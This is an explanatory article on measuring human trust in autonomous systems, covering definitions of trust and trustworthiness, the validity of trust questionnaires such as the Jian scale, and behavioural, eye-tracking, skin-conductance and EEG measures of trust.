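# Testbeds and Standards for Measuring Human Trust in Autonomous Systems

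## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean

Trust in autonomous systems is a topic in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering concerned with how people work with machines. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without continuous human control, such as a self-driving car or a ground robot that plans its own route. A person, called the operator, still supervises the system, rides in it or acts on its recommendations, and has to judge when to leave it alone and when to step in. Researchers study this judgement by recording what operators think of a system, what they do with it and how well it performs.

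Operators sometimes trust automation too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that supplied the field's most common definition of trust, gives examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' benefits.

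Raising trust would have helped in the mills but done harm on the ship's bridge, so a tester cannot treat more trust as a better result. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), written for people who test US military equipment, warns against maximising trust for this reason and notes that vendors generally have an interest in doing so. The tester has to find out whether the person's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness, which requires measuring both the person and the machine.

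### Two definitions of trust

An imaginary case helps distinguish the terms. A company sells an automated driver, which is software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car by itself. The software is dependable on flat land, but the company never trained it for mountains, and nobody has grounds to count on it there. A passenger who wants to get to work can switch it on or drive the car themselves.

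*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people in workplaces as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. For Lee and See, who write about machines, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation.

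Both definitions require a goal, which here is the trip to work. They also require uncertainty, because a passenger who knew exactly what the car would do would not need to trust it, and vulnerability, meaning that the passenger has something to lose. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate trust in AI, notes that people can cooperate without trust where nobody is vulnerable. The last condition, a choice, is less explicit in the wording. Mayer and colleagues take it from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who holds that a person trusts when they choose one action over others knowing it may end in disappointment, and is only confident if they never consider an alternative.

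Definitions place trust at different points between thinking and acting. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a passenger believes that the car has handled this road well, feels favourably towards it, decides to switch on its automation, and does so. Lee and See define trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour, which is using the system or following its advice, whatever the person feels about it. They don't define trust as an intention or behaviour because those are also affected by workload, self-confidence and other influences that have little to do with the machine.

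For Mayer and colleagues, trust is the intention. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two papers describe neighbouring steps of one process. A person forms an intention by weighing their attitude towards the system against what they expect to happen without it. An exhausted passenger who thinks the automated driver is mediocre may still switch it on because driving tired seems worse. This account of the process seems right, but the word "trust" remains ambiguous, since Wisniewski and colleagues keep it for the intention and call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". The more recent *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) still blurs the distinction by defining trust as a "decision or disposition to rely" on a system. Researchers can log a decision but have to ask about or infer a disposition, so this definition leaves open which instrument to use. The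 attitude sense is more convenient for measurement, and *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview of research on driving automation, calls Lee and See's definition the most widely adopted.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine can be trusted at all. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom the truster sees as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. It is unclear whether an automated driver meets this condition. Philosophers widely accept that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) puts it in a discussion of honesty in AI systems, and a car may be unable to supply that factor. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that there can be trust if the user attributes intent to the system, and that otherwise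 the relation may be only reliance. Lee and See require only an expectation of help under risk. Their definition is easier to work with because a tester can find out whether a passenger expects the car to get them to work, but would find it much harder to learn whether the passenger thinks the car intends to.

### What the system deserves

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task under given conditions. Unlike trust, it is a property of the system rather than the person. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel et al., 2024) calls a system trustworthy in a scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario. By this definition, the automated driver is trustworthy on the plain, but no one has shown that it is trustworthy on a mountain pass.

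They add that a system is trustworthy overall if it passes in every scenario within its "operational design domain", the range of conditions for which its makers designed it. If the company declares that the automated driver is for flat land only, the car can therefore be labelled "trustworthy" even if it cannot handle mountains. The label would be accurate, but a passenger who read it before a mountain drive could still come to harm, so it is safer to state the conditions along with the label.

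"Trustworthiness" has a second ambiguity. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) says the word can mean either a property that leads people to trust a system or a property that justifies their trust. Only the second sense gives a standard for judging trust, since an expensive-looking dashboard can win trust without justifying it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found a tension between scholars who think transparency justifies trust and others who think demonstrated reliability does, even if the system is opaque. If trustworthiness is defined as meeting requirements, the dispute becomes one about who writes them. Razin and Alexander observe that an operator, a regulator and the public may each need a different level and kind of evidence about the same machine.

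Over-trust is trust that exceeds trustworthiness. Suppose a passenger has crossed the plain every working day for a year without incident and leaves the automated driver on when the road begins to climb. None of that year's experience shows how the system handles mountains. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues for this reason that researchers should count experience in distinct situations rather than in hours or kilometres. It describes a road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 drivers took the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Trust grew steeply after the first session and was stable from the fifth. The same work suggests that drivers forget limitations they never meet on the road, even though these drivers had read the manual. The passenger might likewise forget a printed warning about mountains.

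Under-trust is the opposite error. After one frightening descent, another passenger refuses to use the automated driver anywhere, even on the flat roads where it does well. Razin and Alexander call it "contagion" when a failure in one function lowers trust in others, whether or not the functions are connected.

A passenger who trusts the car moderately on every road can make both errors, trusting it too little on the plain and too much on the pass. Asked "How much do you trust the car?", the passenger would give a middling rating that hides both. Mayer and colleagues insist that any such question also specify "trust them to do what?" The answer may need to be more specific than a type of road. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on ground robots that people steer from a distance, notes that an operator might trust a robot's terrain mapping but distrust its path planning. Trust is calibrated when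 it matches trustworthiness for each function and on each road.

### Where the terms come apart

Separating trust, reliance and trustworthiness makes some awkward cases easier to describe. A delivery driver may distrust a car's automated driver but keep it on at all times because their employer requires it. The car's log would then show complete reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure people's use of AI advice, acknowledge that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, in which an employee cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. The manager's threat removes the employee's risk, whereas the employer's order removes the delivery driver's choice but not the danger of a crash.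 A researcher could still ask about the delivery driver's attitude, but could not infer trust from the reliance in the log because the driver had no choice.

People can also trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. For example, a passenger on a two-minute trip to the station might be happy to hand over control but not bother. The log would show no reliance, and it would be a mistake to interpret that as distrust. Wisniewski and colleagues consider use a reliable measure of trust only when an experiment controls for such outside influences.

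The hardest case is trust that is correct by luck. A passenger trusts an automated car on flat land because its touchscreen looks expensive. The car is dependable there, so the level of trust is correct, but the touchscreen doesn't affect how the car drives. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a similar example with a polished interface and call such trust unwarranted. They define trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it, so that changing what the system can do would change the trust. A large development budget may pay for both a good interface and a good model, in which case the passenger's bad reasoning will keep leading to the correct level of trust.

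Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. The experimenter measures trust, makes the system worse or better, and then measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. This is a good idea, but people need some way to notice that the system has changed. A passenger who relies on a safety agency's rating has sensible grounds for trust, and Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion as a legitimate source. But a new software fault would not affect that passenger's trust until the agency tested the car again.

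Someone who trusts the automated driver on every kind of road, but happens to drive only on flat land, will also avoid bad trips by luck, and no test on flat land would reveal a problem with their trust.

### Testbeds, standards and sound measures

A testbed is a repeatable task environment, with instruments, in which people use a system while researchers record their trust or reliance. To catch that passenger's mistake with the automated driver, a testbed might include a driving simulator with a steep road, a log of when the passenger takes the wheel, and a questionnaire. Razin and Alexander advise matching a simulation's realism to the research question, so rough scenery may be enough. Danger is harder to simulate, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires perceived risk, so that asking people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measures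 neither trust nor trustworthiness. The experimenter therefore has to put something else at stake.

A standard is a published document, binding or voluntary, that fixes definitions, requirements or test methods. If two laboratories follow the same standard, readers can compare their results. Some standards are still being developed. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that a US defence programme begun in 2023 assigned a military laboratory to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled armaments.

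The reliability of a measure is its consistency, not the dependability of the machine. Lee and See report that Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a well-known questionnaire on trust in other people, had an internal consistency of .76. Internal consistency is how well the questions agree with one another, and 1 would be perfect. When people took the questionnaire again seven months later, the two sets of scores correlated at .56, so the earlier scores accounted for less than a third of the variation in the later ones. That is modest for a scale meant to capture a lasting trait. The same figure would be harder to interpret for trust in a particular machine, because that trust should change when the machine fails.

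Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. Even a perfectly consistent measure can lack it, as with the log of the delivery driver under orders, which measures obedience rather than trust. Wisniewski and colleagues found that many questionnaires mix items about trust, such as "The algorithm helps me achieve my goals", with items about understanding, such as "I understand what the algorithm should do". Understanding may contribute to trust, but a passenger who understands exactly why the automated driver is unfit for mountains should score high on the second item and still distrust the car on mountain roads. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 surveys of trust in automation, robots and computers, and report wide variation in how well their developers have shown them to be reliable and valid.

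## Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust a system

Trust is an attitude, which a system's log can't directly record, so most researchers ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The usual questionnaire is a scale, a set of statements about the system, called items, that a person rates with numbers. The researcher averages the ratings into one or more scores. A scale takes longer to answer than a single question, but its result depends less on how a person interprets any one word.

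Some trust scales are far better validated than others, so a tester has to look at how a scale was built and not rely on its name.

### How developers build a scale

Developers first write many candidate items, drawing on theory, earlier questionnaires or the words that ordinary people use. They give the items to a sample of people and compute the correlation between every pair. They then use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could explain these correlations. For example, people who rate an automated car as "dependable" will probably also rate it as "reliable", whereas their opinion of its paintwork may vary independently. The first two items would then share a factor, but the third would not. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor, and developers usually drop items with low loadings. Researchers can use exploratory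 analysis to estimate the number of factors from the data, or confirmatory analysis to test a structure they specified beforehand, preferably on new people.

The usual figure for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. If all items vary equally, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha rises with length. Twelve items that correlate at .57 on average give an alpha of .94, and three items would need an average correlation of .84 to match it. A very high alpha on a short scale is not entirely good news, because the items may just repeat one question in different words.

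A consistent scale may still lack construct validity. To validate it, developers show people a dependable and an undependable version of a system and check that the scores differ. They also check that scores correlate with related measures and predict what people intend or do.

### The scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The most common trust questionnaire in research on automation and AI has 12 items. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published it in a journal in 2000, and *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how they built it. Earlier researchers had taken their items from theory, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by "trust" and find out whether that meaning changes when the other party is a machine.

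Jian and colleagues first asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to judge whether each of 138 words related to trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied 38 more words. The team discarded irrelevant or ambiguous words and kept 96. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word relates to trust or to distrust, thinking of people, automated systems or trust in general. From these ratings, the team chose 30 words with strong positive or negative links to trust. Another 30 participants then rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of those words, with ten people assigned to each kind of trust.

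Factor analysis of the students' ratings gave eight factors for trust in machines, but they were hard to interpret. The team then used cluster analysis, which groups words that people judge to be similar, and wrote a statement for each of 12 clusters. "Cruel" and "harm" became "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome". Other statements left out more of their clusters' meaning. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love". The finished form has five unfavourable statements followed by seven favourable ones, and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

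No participant in these three studies rated an actual machine. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said it could be validated by making a system worse and checking that people both rely on it less and give it lower scores.

George Mason University hosts a database that rates questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction against 13 guidelines for good construction. Its reviewers credit the Jian scale with meeting 6 of them. They give credit for explaining how the team generated and removed items, but mark the scale down for having no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. Participants rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements, and the reviewers say it is unclear whether anyone tested those statements. They also say the published clusters seem to match those for trust between people, although the scale is meant to measure trust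 in machines.

A later 19-item scale by Moritz Körber does better, meeting 8 of 13 guidelines (62%) according to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry. Körber defined trust, reported the factor loadings and tested both reliability and validity, but added two items after the analysis. Neither scale's developers recruited ten people per initial item or ran a further test of the factor structure. The checklist covers only each scale's original development, which puts the Jian scale at a disadvantage because other researchers have since done much of the missing validation.

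McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave the scale to two groups of 270 people who had read a description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Some read about a good version and others about one that performed badly or lacked integrity. Trust was always higher for the good version, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. The scale's alpha was .94 in both groups. Scharowski and colleagues showed videos to 1,485 people in the United States. The average of the seven favourable items was 4.57 for a chatbot that answered basic questions correctly and 2.00 for one that got them wrong.

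These were easy tests. The bad chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and any useful trust scale would detect the difference. It is less clear whether the scale could detect a small drop in reliability, which an operator is more likely to face.

### Are trust and distrust one dimension or two?

Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust. Their evidence was that when students rated words with machines in mind, a word's average rating for trust correlated at −.95 with its average rating for distrust. This shows that the two words have opposite meanings, but it doesn't rule out that a person can both trust and distrust the same machine. Similarly, if people rated how closely various foods relate to "sweet" and to "sour", the two sets of ratings might run in opposite directions even though some foods, such as lemon tart, are both.

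When people rate actual systems, the favourable and unfavourable items separate into two factors. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study by Spain and colleagues that found these two factors among 60 students working with an automated aid. Wright and colleagues found them again in 503 completed forms from six US Army experiments. After they reverse-scored the unfavourable items, the two factors correlated at only .56.

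Scharowski and colleagues compared one-factor and two-factor models using several indices of how well a model reproduces the observed correlations. RMSEA, which should be below .06, was .157 with one factor and .103 with two. CFI, which should be at least .95, rose from .887 to .952. The two-factor model clearly fits better, although by RMSEA it still doesn't fit well. Alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items.

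Every trust item is favourable and every distrust item is unfavourable, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will rate both sets highly, which weakens the negative correlation between them. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that usability questionnaires have also split into two factors, and that usability researchers attributed the split to wording. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, could not rule out this explanation either.

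Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are theoretical reasons to expect trust and distrust to be separate attitudes. On this view, distrust is more than a lack of trust, because it comes with stronger negative emotions and leads people to protect themselves. Their data give this some support, since positive emotion correlated moderately with trust but only weakly with distrust. A better test would include unfavourable items about trust ("I lack confidence in the system") and check whether they load on the trust factor or the distrust factor.

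Wright and colleagues tried to show the benefit of separate trust and distrust scores by reanalysing an experiment in which 20 participants worked with an agent that explained its reasoning to different degrees. They argued for separating the scores because trust and distrust changed differently across the four conditions. However, the averages moved in opposite directions, which would also happen if distrust were simply the opposite of trust. A more persuasive result is that the trust score was related to how reliable participants thought the agent was in all four conditions, while the distrust score was related to it in only one. With 20 participants, this result is only suggestive.

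To see why the choice matters, suppose two passengers fill in the questionnaire about an automated driver. The first has used it for a year, mostly without trouble, but had one frightening descent. The second used it for the first time this morning.

| Item | Experienced passenger | New passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | 3 | 1 |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 3 | 1 |
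| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 4 | 2 |
| 4. I am wary of the system | 5 | 2 |
| 5. The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 5 | 1 |
| 6. I am confident in the system | 5 | 3 |
| 7. The system provides security | 4 | 3 |
| 8. The system has integrity | 4 | 3 |
| 9. The system is dependable | 5 | 4 |
| 10. The system is reliable | 5 | 4 |
| 11. I can trust the system | 4 | 3 |
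| 12. I am familiar with the system | 7 | 1 |
| **One combined score** | **4.50** | **4.50** |
| **Trust score (items 6–12)** | **4.86** | **3.00** |
| **Distrust score (items 1–5)** | **4.00** | **1.40** |

The researcher calculates the combined score by subtracting each of the first five ratings from 8, so that a high number always means more trust, and then averaging all 12. Both passengers score 4.50. By scoring trust and distrust separately, the researcher can see that the experienced passenger has reasons both to trust and to distrust the car, while the new one has little basis for either. This difference matters to an engineer because a warning about steep roads might help the experienced passenger, whereas the new one may only need more time in the car.

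Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers never to combine the items into one score. This seems right even for someone who believes in a single dimension, because readers can calculate the combined score from the two separate scores, but not the other way around.

### Biased forms and altered items

The questionnaire itself may influence the answers. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, tested the Jian scale and found that it skews towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias could be widespread. The fixed order of the items is a likely cause. The first five items are negative, and respondents who have just judged that a system is neither deceptive nor underhanded may then rate it higher on positive items such as "dependable". Researchers can guard against this by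 randomizing the order of the items.

A constant bias would barely affect a comparison of two cars rated on the same questionnaire, but it could seriously mislead a tester who took any average above the midpoint of 4 as proof that operators trust the machine.

Researchers also rewrite the items. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate from *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak and colleagues, 2021) that more than half of publications modify the validated questionnaires they use. They say that researchers rarely check the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) likewise warns that altering the components of a validated measure can easily undermine its validity.

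Rewording one item can noticeably change a trust score. Suppose a laboratory changes "I am familiar with the system" to "I am familiar with systems of this kind". The new passenger has ridden in many other automated cars, so they answer 6 instead of 1. Their trust score rises from 3.00 to 3.71, although their opinion of this car is the same. In the experiment that Wright and colleagues reanalysed, the largest difference in average trust between any two conditions was 0.66. If one laboratory used the old item and another used the new one, a reader could mistake the effect of the wording for a difference in trust of that size.

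Deleting the item also causes problems. The two passengers had the same combined score on all 12 items, but on the remaining 11 the experienced passenger scores 4.27 and the new one 4.82. There are good reasons to delete it, though. Familiarity is different from trust, and Wright and colleagues found that this item fitted the others poorly and suggested rewording or removing it. A laboratory that agrees could still administer all 12 items and report the results with and without the last one.

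Even the validation studies changed the wording. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "the system" with "the AI", while noting evidence that a technology's name affects how people judge it. Some changes are hard to avoid, because "the system" does not specify which function or which road the passenger should have in mind. Researchers could instead leave the items unchanged and put this detail in the instructions, for example by asking people to answer only for mountain driving. This might also affect the answers, but every laboratory would at least use the same 12 statements.

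### The main alternatives

Other scales differ in length and in what they include under trust.

| Scale | Items | Intended use | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-TIAS | 3 | Repeated measurement with little interruption | Trust |
| TOAST | 9 | Tests of automated systems, first among military-affiliated operators | Understanding; performance |
| Körber's Trust in Automation | 19 | Finding out what a user's trust in automation rests on | Six, including trust itself |
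| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | 20 (16 in the first version) | Robots that may have social or moral roles | Five, including competence and ethics |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI (TPS-HRI) | 40 (14 in the short form) | Robots, before and after people work with them | One percentage |

McGrath and colleagues made the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) because stopping an operator to answer the 12 questions of the Jian scale disrupts the task under study. They kept items 6, 10 and 11, which cover confidence, reliability and trust. They then ran studies with 182 and 180 new participants, who filled in either the short or the full form. Scores on the short form fell when a virtual assistant performed badly or lacked integrity, even though none of the three items is about integrity.

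Alpha for the short form was .97 in both studies. By the formula above, this implies an average correlation of about .92 between items, so the three items are almost the same question. This overlap is acceptable for tracking changes over an hour's work. But all three items are favourable, so the experienced passenger would score 4.67 and the new one 3.33, and the scores would not show that the experienced passenger is wary of the car.

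Körber's scale is better for finding out why someone trusts a system. It has separate items on whether the system is competent, whether its behaviour is understandable, whether the user knows similar systems, whether the developers are trustworthy and whether the user tends to trust automation in general. Only two items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", ask about trust directly. The separate scores are useful because a passenger who dislikes the manufacturer needs a different remedy from one who cannot tell what the car will do next. Averaging all 19 items would mix trust with its causes. The database's reviewers also did not accept that the items capture trust as Körber defined it.

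Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's MDMT covers moral qualities as well as performance. Its current version has items on whether a robot is reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent. People can also answer that a word does not fit the robot, which is sensible given the dispute over whether machines can be trusted in the way that people can. On the Jian scale, someone who thinks that a car cannot have integrity has no way to say so and has to pick a number. The moral items may be worthwhile for a robot in a care home, but are harder to justify for cruise control.

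Kristin Schaefer's TPS-HRI, with 40 items, is the longest of these scales. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a certain way, such as functioning successfully or acting consistently. The scale takes too long to repeat during a task, but some answers are close to predictions, which testers can check directly against a performance log. For example, they can see the error if an operator expects a robot to function successfully 90% of the time and it does so only 60% of the time. They can't check a rating of 5 out of 7 for "dependable" this way.

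### What the scores predict

In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included the Jian score explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. The S-TIAS predicted intentions about as well. These results are less impressive than they sound because participants had only read about the system, and they rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation" in the same sitting as "I can trust the AI assistant". McGrath and colleagues had also chosen the three S-TIAS items partly for their correlation with intentions, although they tested the result on new people. They acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for tests against behaviour.

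Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit that advises the government on security, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four items concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". The understanding items do not measure trust itself, since a person may distrust a system because they understand its limitations. The developers argue that people need understanding to reach an appropriate level of trust, which is a reason to measure it but not to add it to the trust score.

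In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) asked 294 people online to play factory workers sorting full bullet cartridges from empty casings. They could sort each item themselves or leave it to an automated assistant called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for some participants and 60% for others. Participants filled in the TOAST questionnaire before training, after a round in which they made one decision at a time, and again after a round in which they had to choose between Helper and doing the work themselves for four items at a time.

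After the first round, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the 60% Helper and had not changed significantly among those with the 90% Helper. A valid scale should show this pattern, and the difference in reliability was subtler than the one between a working chatbot and a broken one. But in the second round, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, even though Helper was as accurate as before. People could no longer decide case by case, and they could now lose up to 100 points for a mistake. Porter and Fealing could not tell which of these changes was responsible, but the scores had fallen for a reason other than Helper's reliability.

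The final TOAST scores did not predict reliance, with a correlation of −.03. However, Porter and Fealing used an unusual measure of reliance, a slope that described how participants' choices changed as the penalty for errors increased. A participant who always used Helper and one who never did would both have a flat slope, despite relying on it to opposite degrees. The result therefore shows that TOAST did not predict sensitivity to penalties, but it does not show whether people with higher scores used Helper more often.

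Different trust scales may not measure the same attitude, so they may not predict the same things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that the Jian scale and a questionnaire based on a theory of trust measured different constructs (*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*). A tester who switches scales halfway through a programme therefore cannot assume that a change in scores is a change in trust.

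A good questionnaire can show that people report more trust in one system than in another, or more today than last week, as long as the items stay the same. It can also reveal distrust among people who have no choice about using the system. It cannot show that the trust is deserved, because the answers contain no independent record of how the system performs. It also doesn't measure skill. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of tests for competent use of generative AI, distinguishes trust scores from evidence that a person can complete a task correctly. People may also act differently from how they answer, as *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports from a driving simulator.

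## Inferring trust from behaviour and the body

Because people's actions may differ from their answers, researchers also look for signs of trust that don't depend on self-report. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn and colleagues, 2021), a review that found 30 ways of measuring trust, sorts them into three families. Self-report measures are questionnaires and ratings. Behavioural measures record what people do with a system, such as taking the wheel from an automated driver. Physiological measures record bodily responses, including eye movements, sweat and brain activity.

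Actions and bodily responses are at best effects of trust, so a researcher who starts from them has to reason backwards to the cause.

### What people do

Most behavioural measures need only a log of events that happen during the task anyway.

| Behaviour | What researchers record | Usual interpretation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Giving the system a task the person could do | More trust | The task is tedious |
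| Intervention | Overriding the system or switching it off | Less trust | The person likes manual control |
| Verification | Checking the system's advice against other information | Less trust | The person has little else to do |
| Monitoring | Time spent watching the system or its task | Less trust | Conditions are dangerous |
| Decision time | Delay before accepting or rejecting advice | Slower means less trust | The question is hard |
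| Response time | Delay in reacting to an event such as an alarm | Slower means more trust | The person is tired |

Researchers interpret a slow reaction as distrust when someone is weighing advice, but as trust when someone is responding to an alarm, because an operator who trusts the system may have stopped paying attention and need time to catch up. Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence for the second interpretation. They consider delegation a stronger sign of trust than passively leaving a system on, because the person has to act and give up control. Whether people verify a system's work depends heavily on what they lose by checking. Even a trusting person may check if they lose nothing, so some experimenters impose a penalty, such as 30 seconds of lost time per check.

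For systems that raise alarms, researchers often use Meyer's 2004 distinction between compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (carrying on as normal when there is none). This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one.

Suppose an airport scanner flags 20 of 100 bags. One screener searches 12 of the flagged bags and also opens 4 of the 80 that the scanner passed. Their compliance is 12/20, or 60%, and their reliance in Meyer's sense is 76/80, or 95%. A second screener searches all 20 flagged bags and opens 12 of the others, so their compliance is 100% and their reliance is 85%. Each screener agreed with the scanner on 88 of the 100 bags. A researcher who recorded only overall agreement would miss that the first screener ignored more alarms and the second opened more bags that the scanner had passed.

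Different faults in the scanner could produce these two habits. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviews evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, whereas missed targets reduce reliance. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports an experiment with 88 people that combined a flight task with a signalling system. It links the two behaviours to separate kinds of trust, one in the system when it signals and the other when it does not. It also proposes that trust affects these behaviours only when the operator has a salient choice and something at risk.

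"Compliance" and "reliance" do not have fixed meanings. In a US Army experiment reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used "compliance" for switching automation on after a prompt and "reliance" for the total time it stayed on. A compliance rate from that experiment is therefore not comparable with the screeners' rates.

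Another problem with agreement is that people may reach the same answer as the system on their own. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) deals with this by first recording each person's own decision, then counting how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from theirs.

### What the body does

An eye tracker records where a person looks. The researcher marks out an area of interest, such as the road or the automation's display, and measures how often and how long the person looks at it. Someone who trusts the automation should look there less. This measure only works while trust is relevant, since a passenger looking at a mountain view may not be checking the car's steering.

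Gaze seems to have some connection with reported trust. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and visual monitoring, although this rests on three correlations, two from a study of 35 people and one from a study of six. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments and found that people looked at the automation less when they trusted its performance. It found no such link for trust based on how the automation worked or why its makers had built it.

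Skin conductance is harder to interpret. Electrodes, usually on the fingers, detect changes in sweat. The theory is that people are less stressed when working with a partner they trust, but sweat increases with mental effort and pleasant excitement as well as with stress and anxiety. A passenger who sweats on a mountain pass may be afraid of the car, afraid of the drop or enjoying the ride. Kohn and colleagues advise against using skin conductance or heart-rate variability as a main measure of trust. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their trust analysis because the suitable ones reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

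Researchers still sometimes treat arousal as if it were trust. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025) tracked heart rate and skin responses in ten-second intervals while participants watched an automated drive on video. When the car made navigation errors, the responses of participants who had been warned of high risk diverged from the others', which the study interprets as a "momentary breach of trust". But a sudden error could also startle someone without changing their trust in the car.

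Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 30 people listening to music. Before each song, one of three systems predicted whether the listener would like it. The systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and listeners rated their trust after every tenth song. Trust ratings were highest for the 80% system and lowest for the 20% system.

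Theta activity, a slow brain rhythm that the team measured over the middle of the forehead region, followed a different order. It was highest for the 50% system, lower for the 20% system and lowest for the 80% system, though the difference between the 50% and 20% systems was not significant. A researcher with only the theta readings could not have told which of the two less accurate systems people trusted more, although the listeners' own ratings separated them clearly. Uncertainty might explain part of the pattern, because a system that is wrong 80% of the time is quite informative if listeners learn to expect the opposite, and Cheung and colleagues found that they did. But if theta tracked only uncertainty, the 20% and 80% systems should have produced similar readings, and they did not.

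### Teaching a computer to label trust

No single signal identifies trust well, so many researchers combine several with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. They divide each recording into short stretches and summarise each stretch with a few numbers, such as average skin conductance, heart rate and time spent looking at the road. They then label each stretch, for example as "high trust" or "low trust". They train the classifier to predict the labels from combinations of these numbers, then test it on recordings that were not used in training.

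*PPTP* (2025) reports how accurately three levels of trust could be predicted in 30 people working with a robot. Skin conductance alone gave the right level 77.3% of the time, and all the body signals together gave it 78.5% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the levels were equally common. Adding data on task performance raised prediction accuracy to 81.1%, although performance is a reason to trust a robot rather than a sign that someone trusts it.

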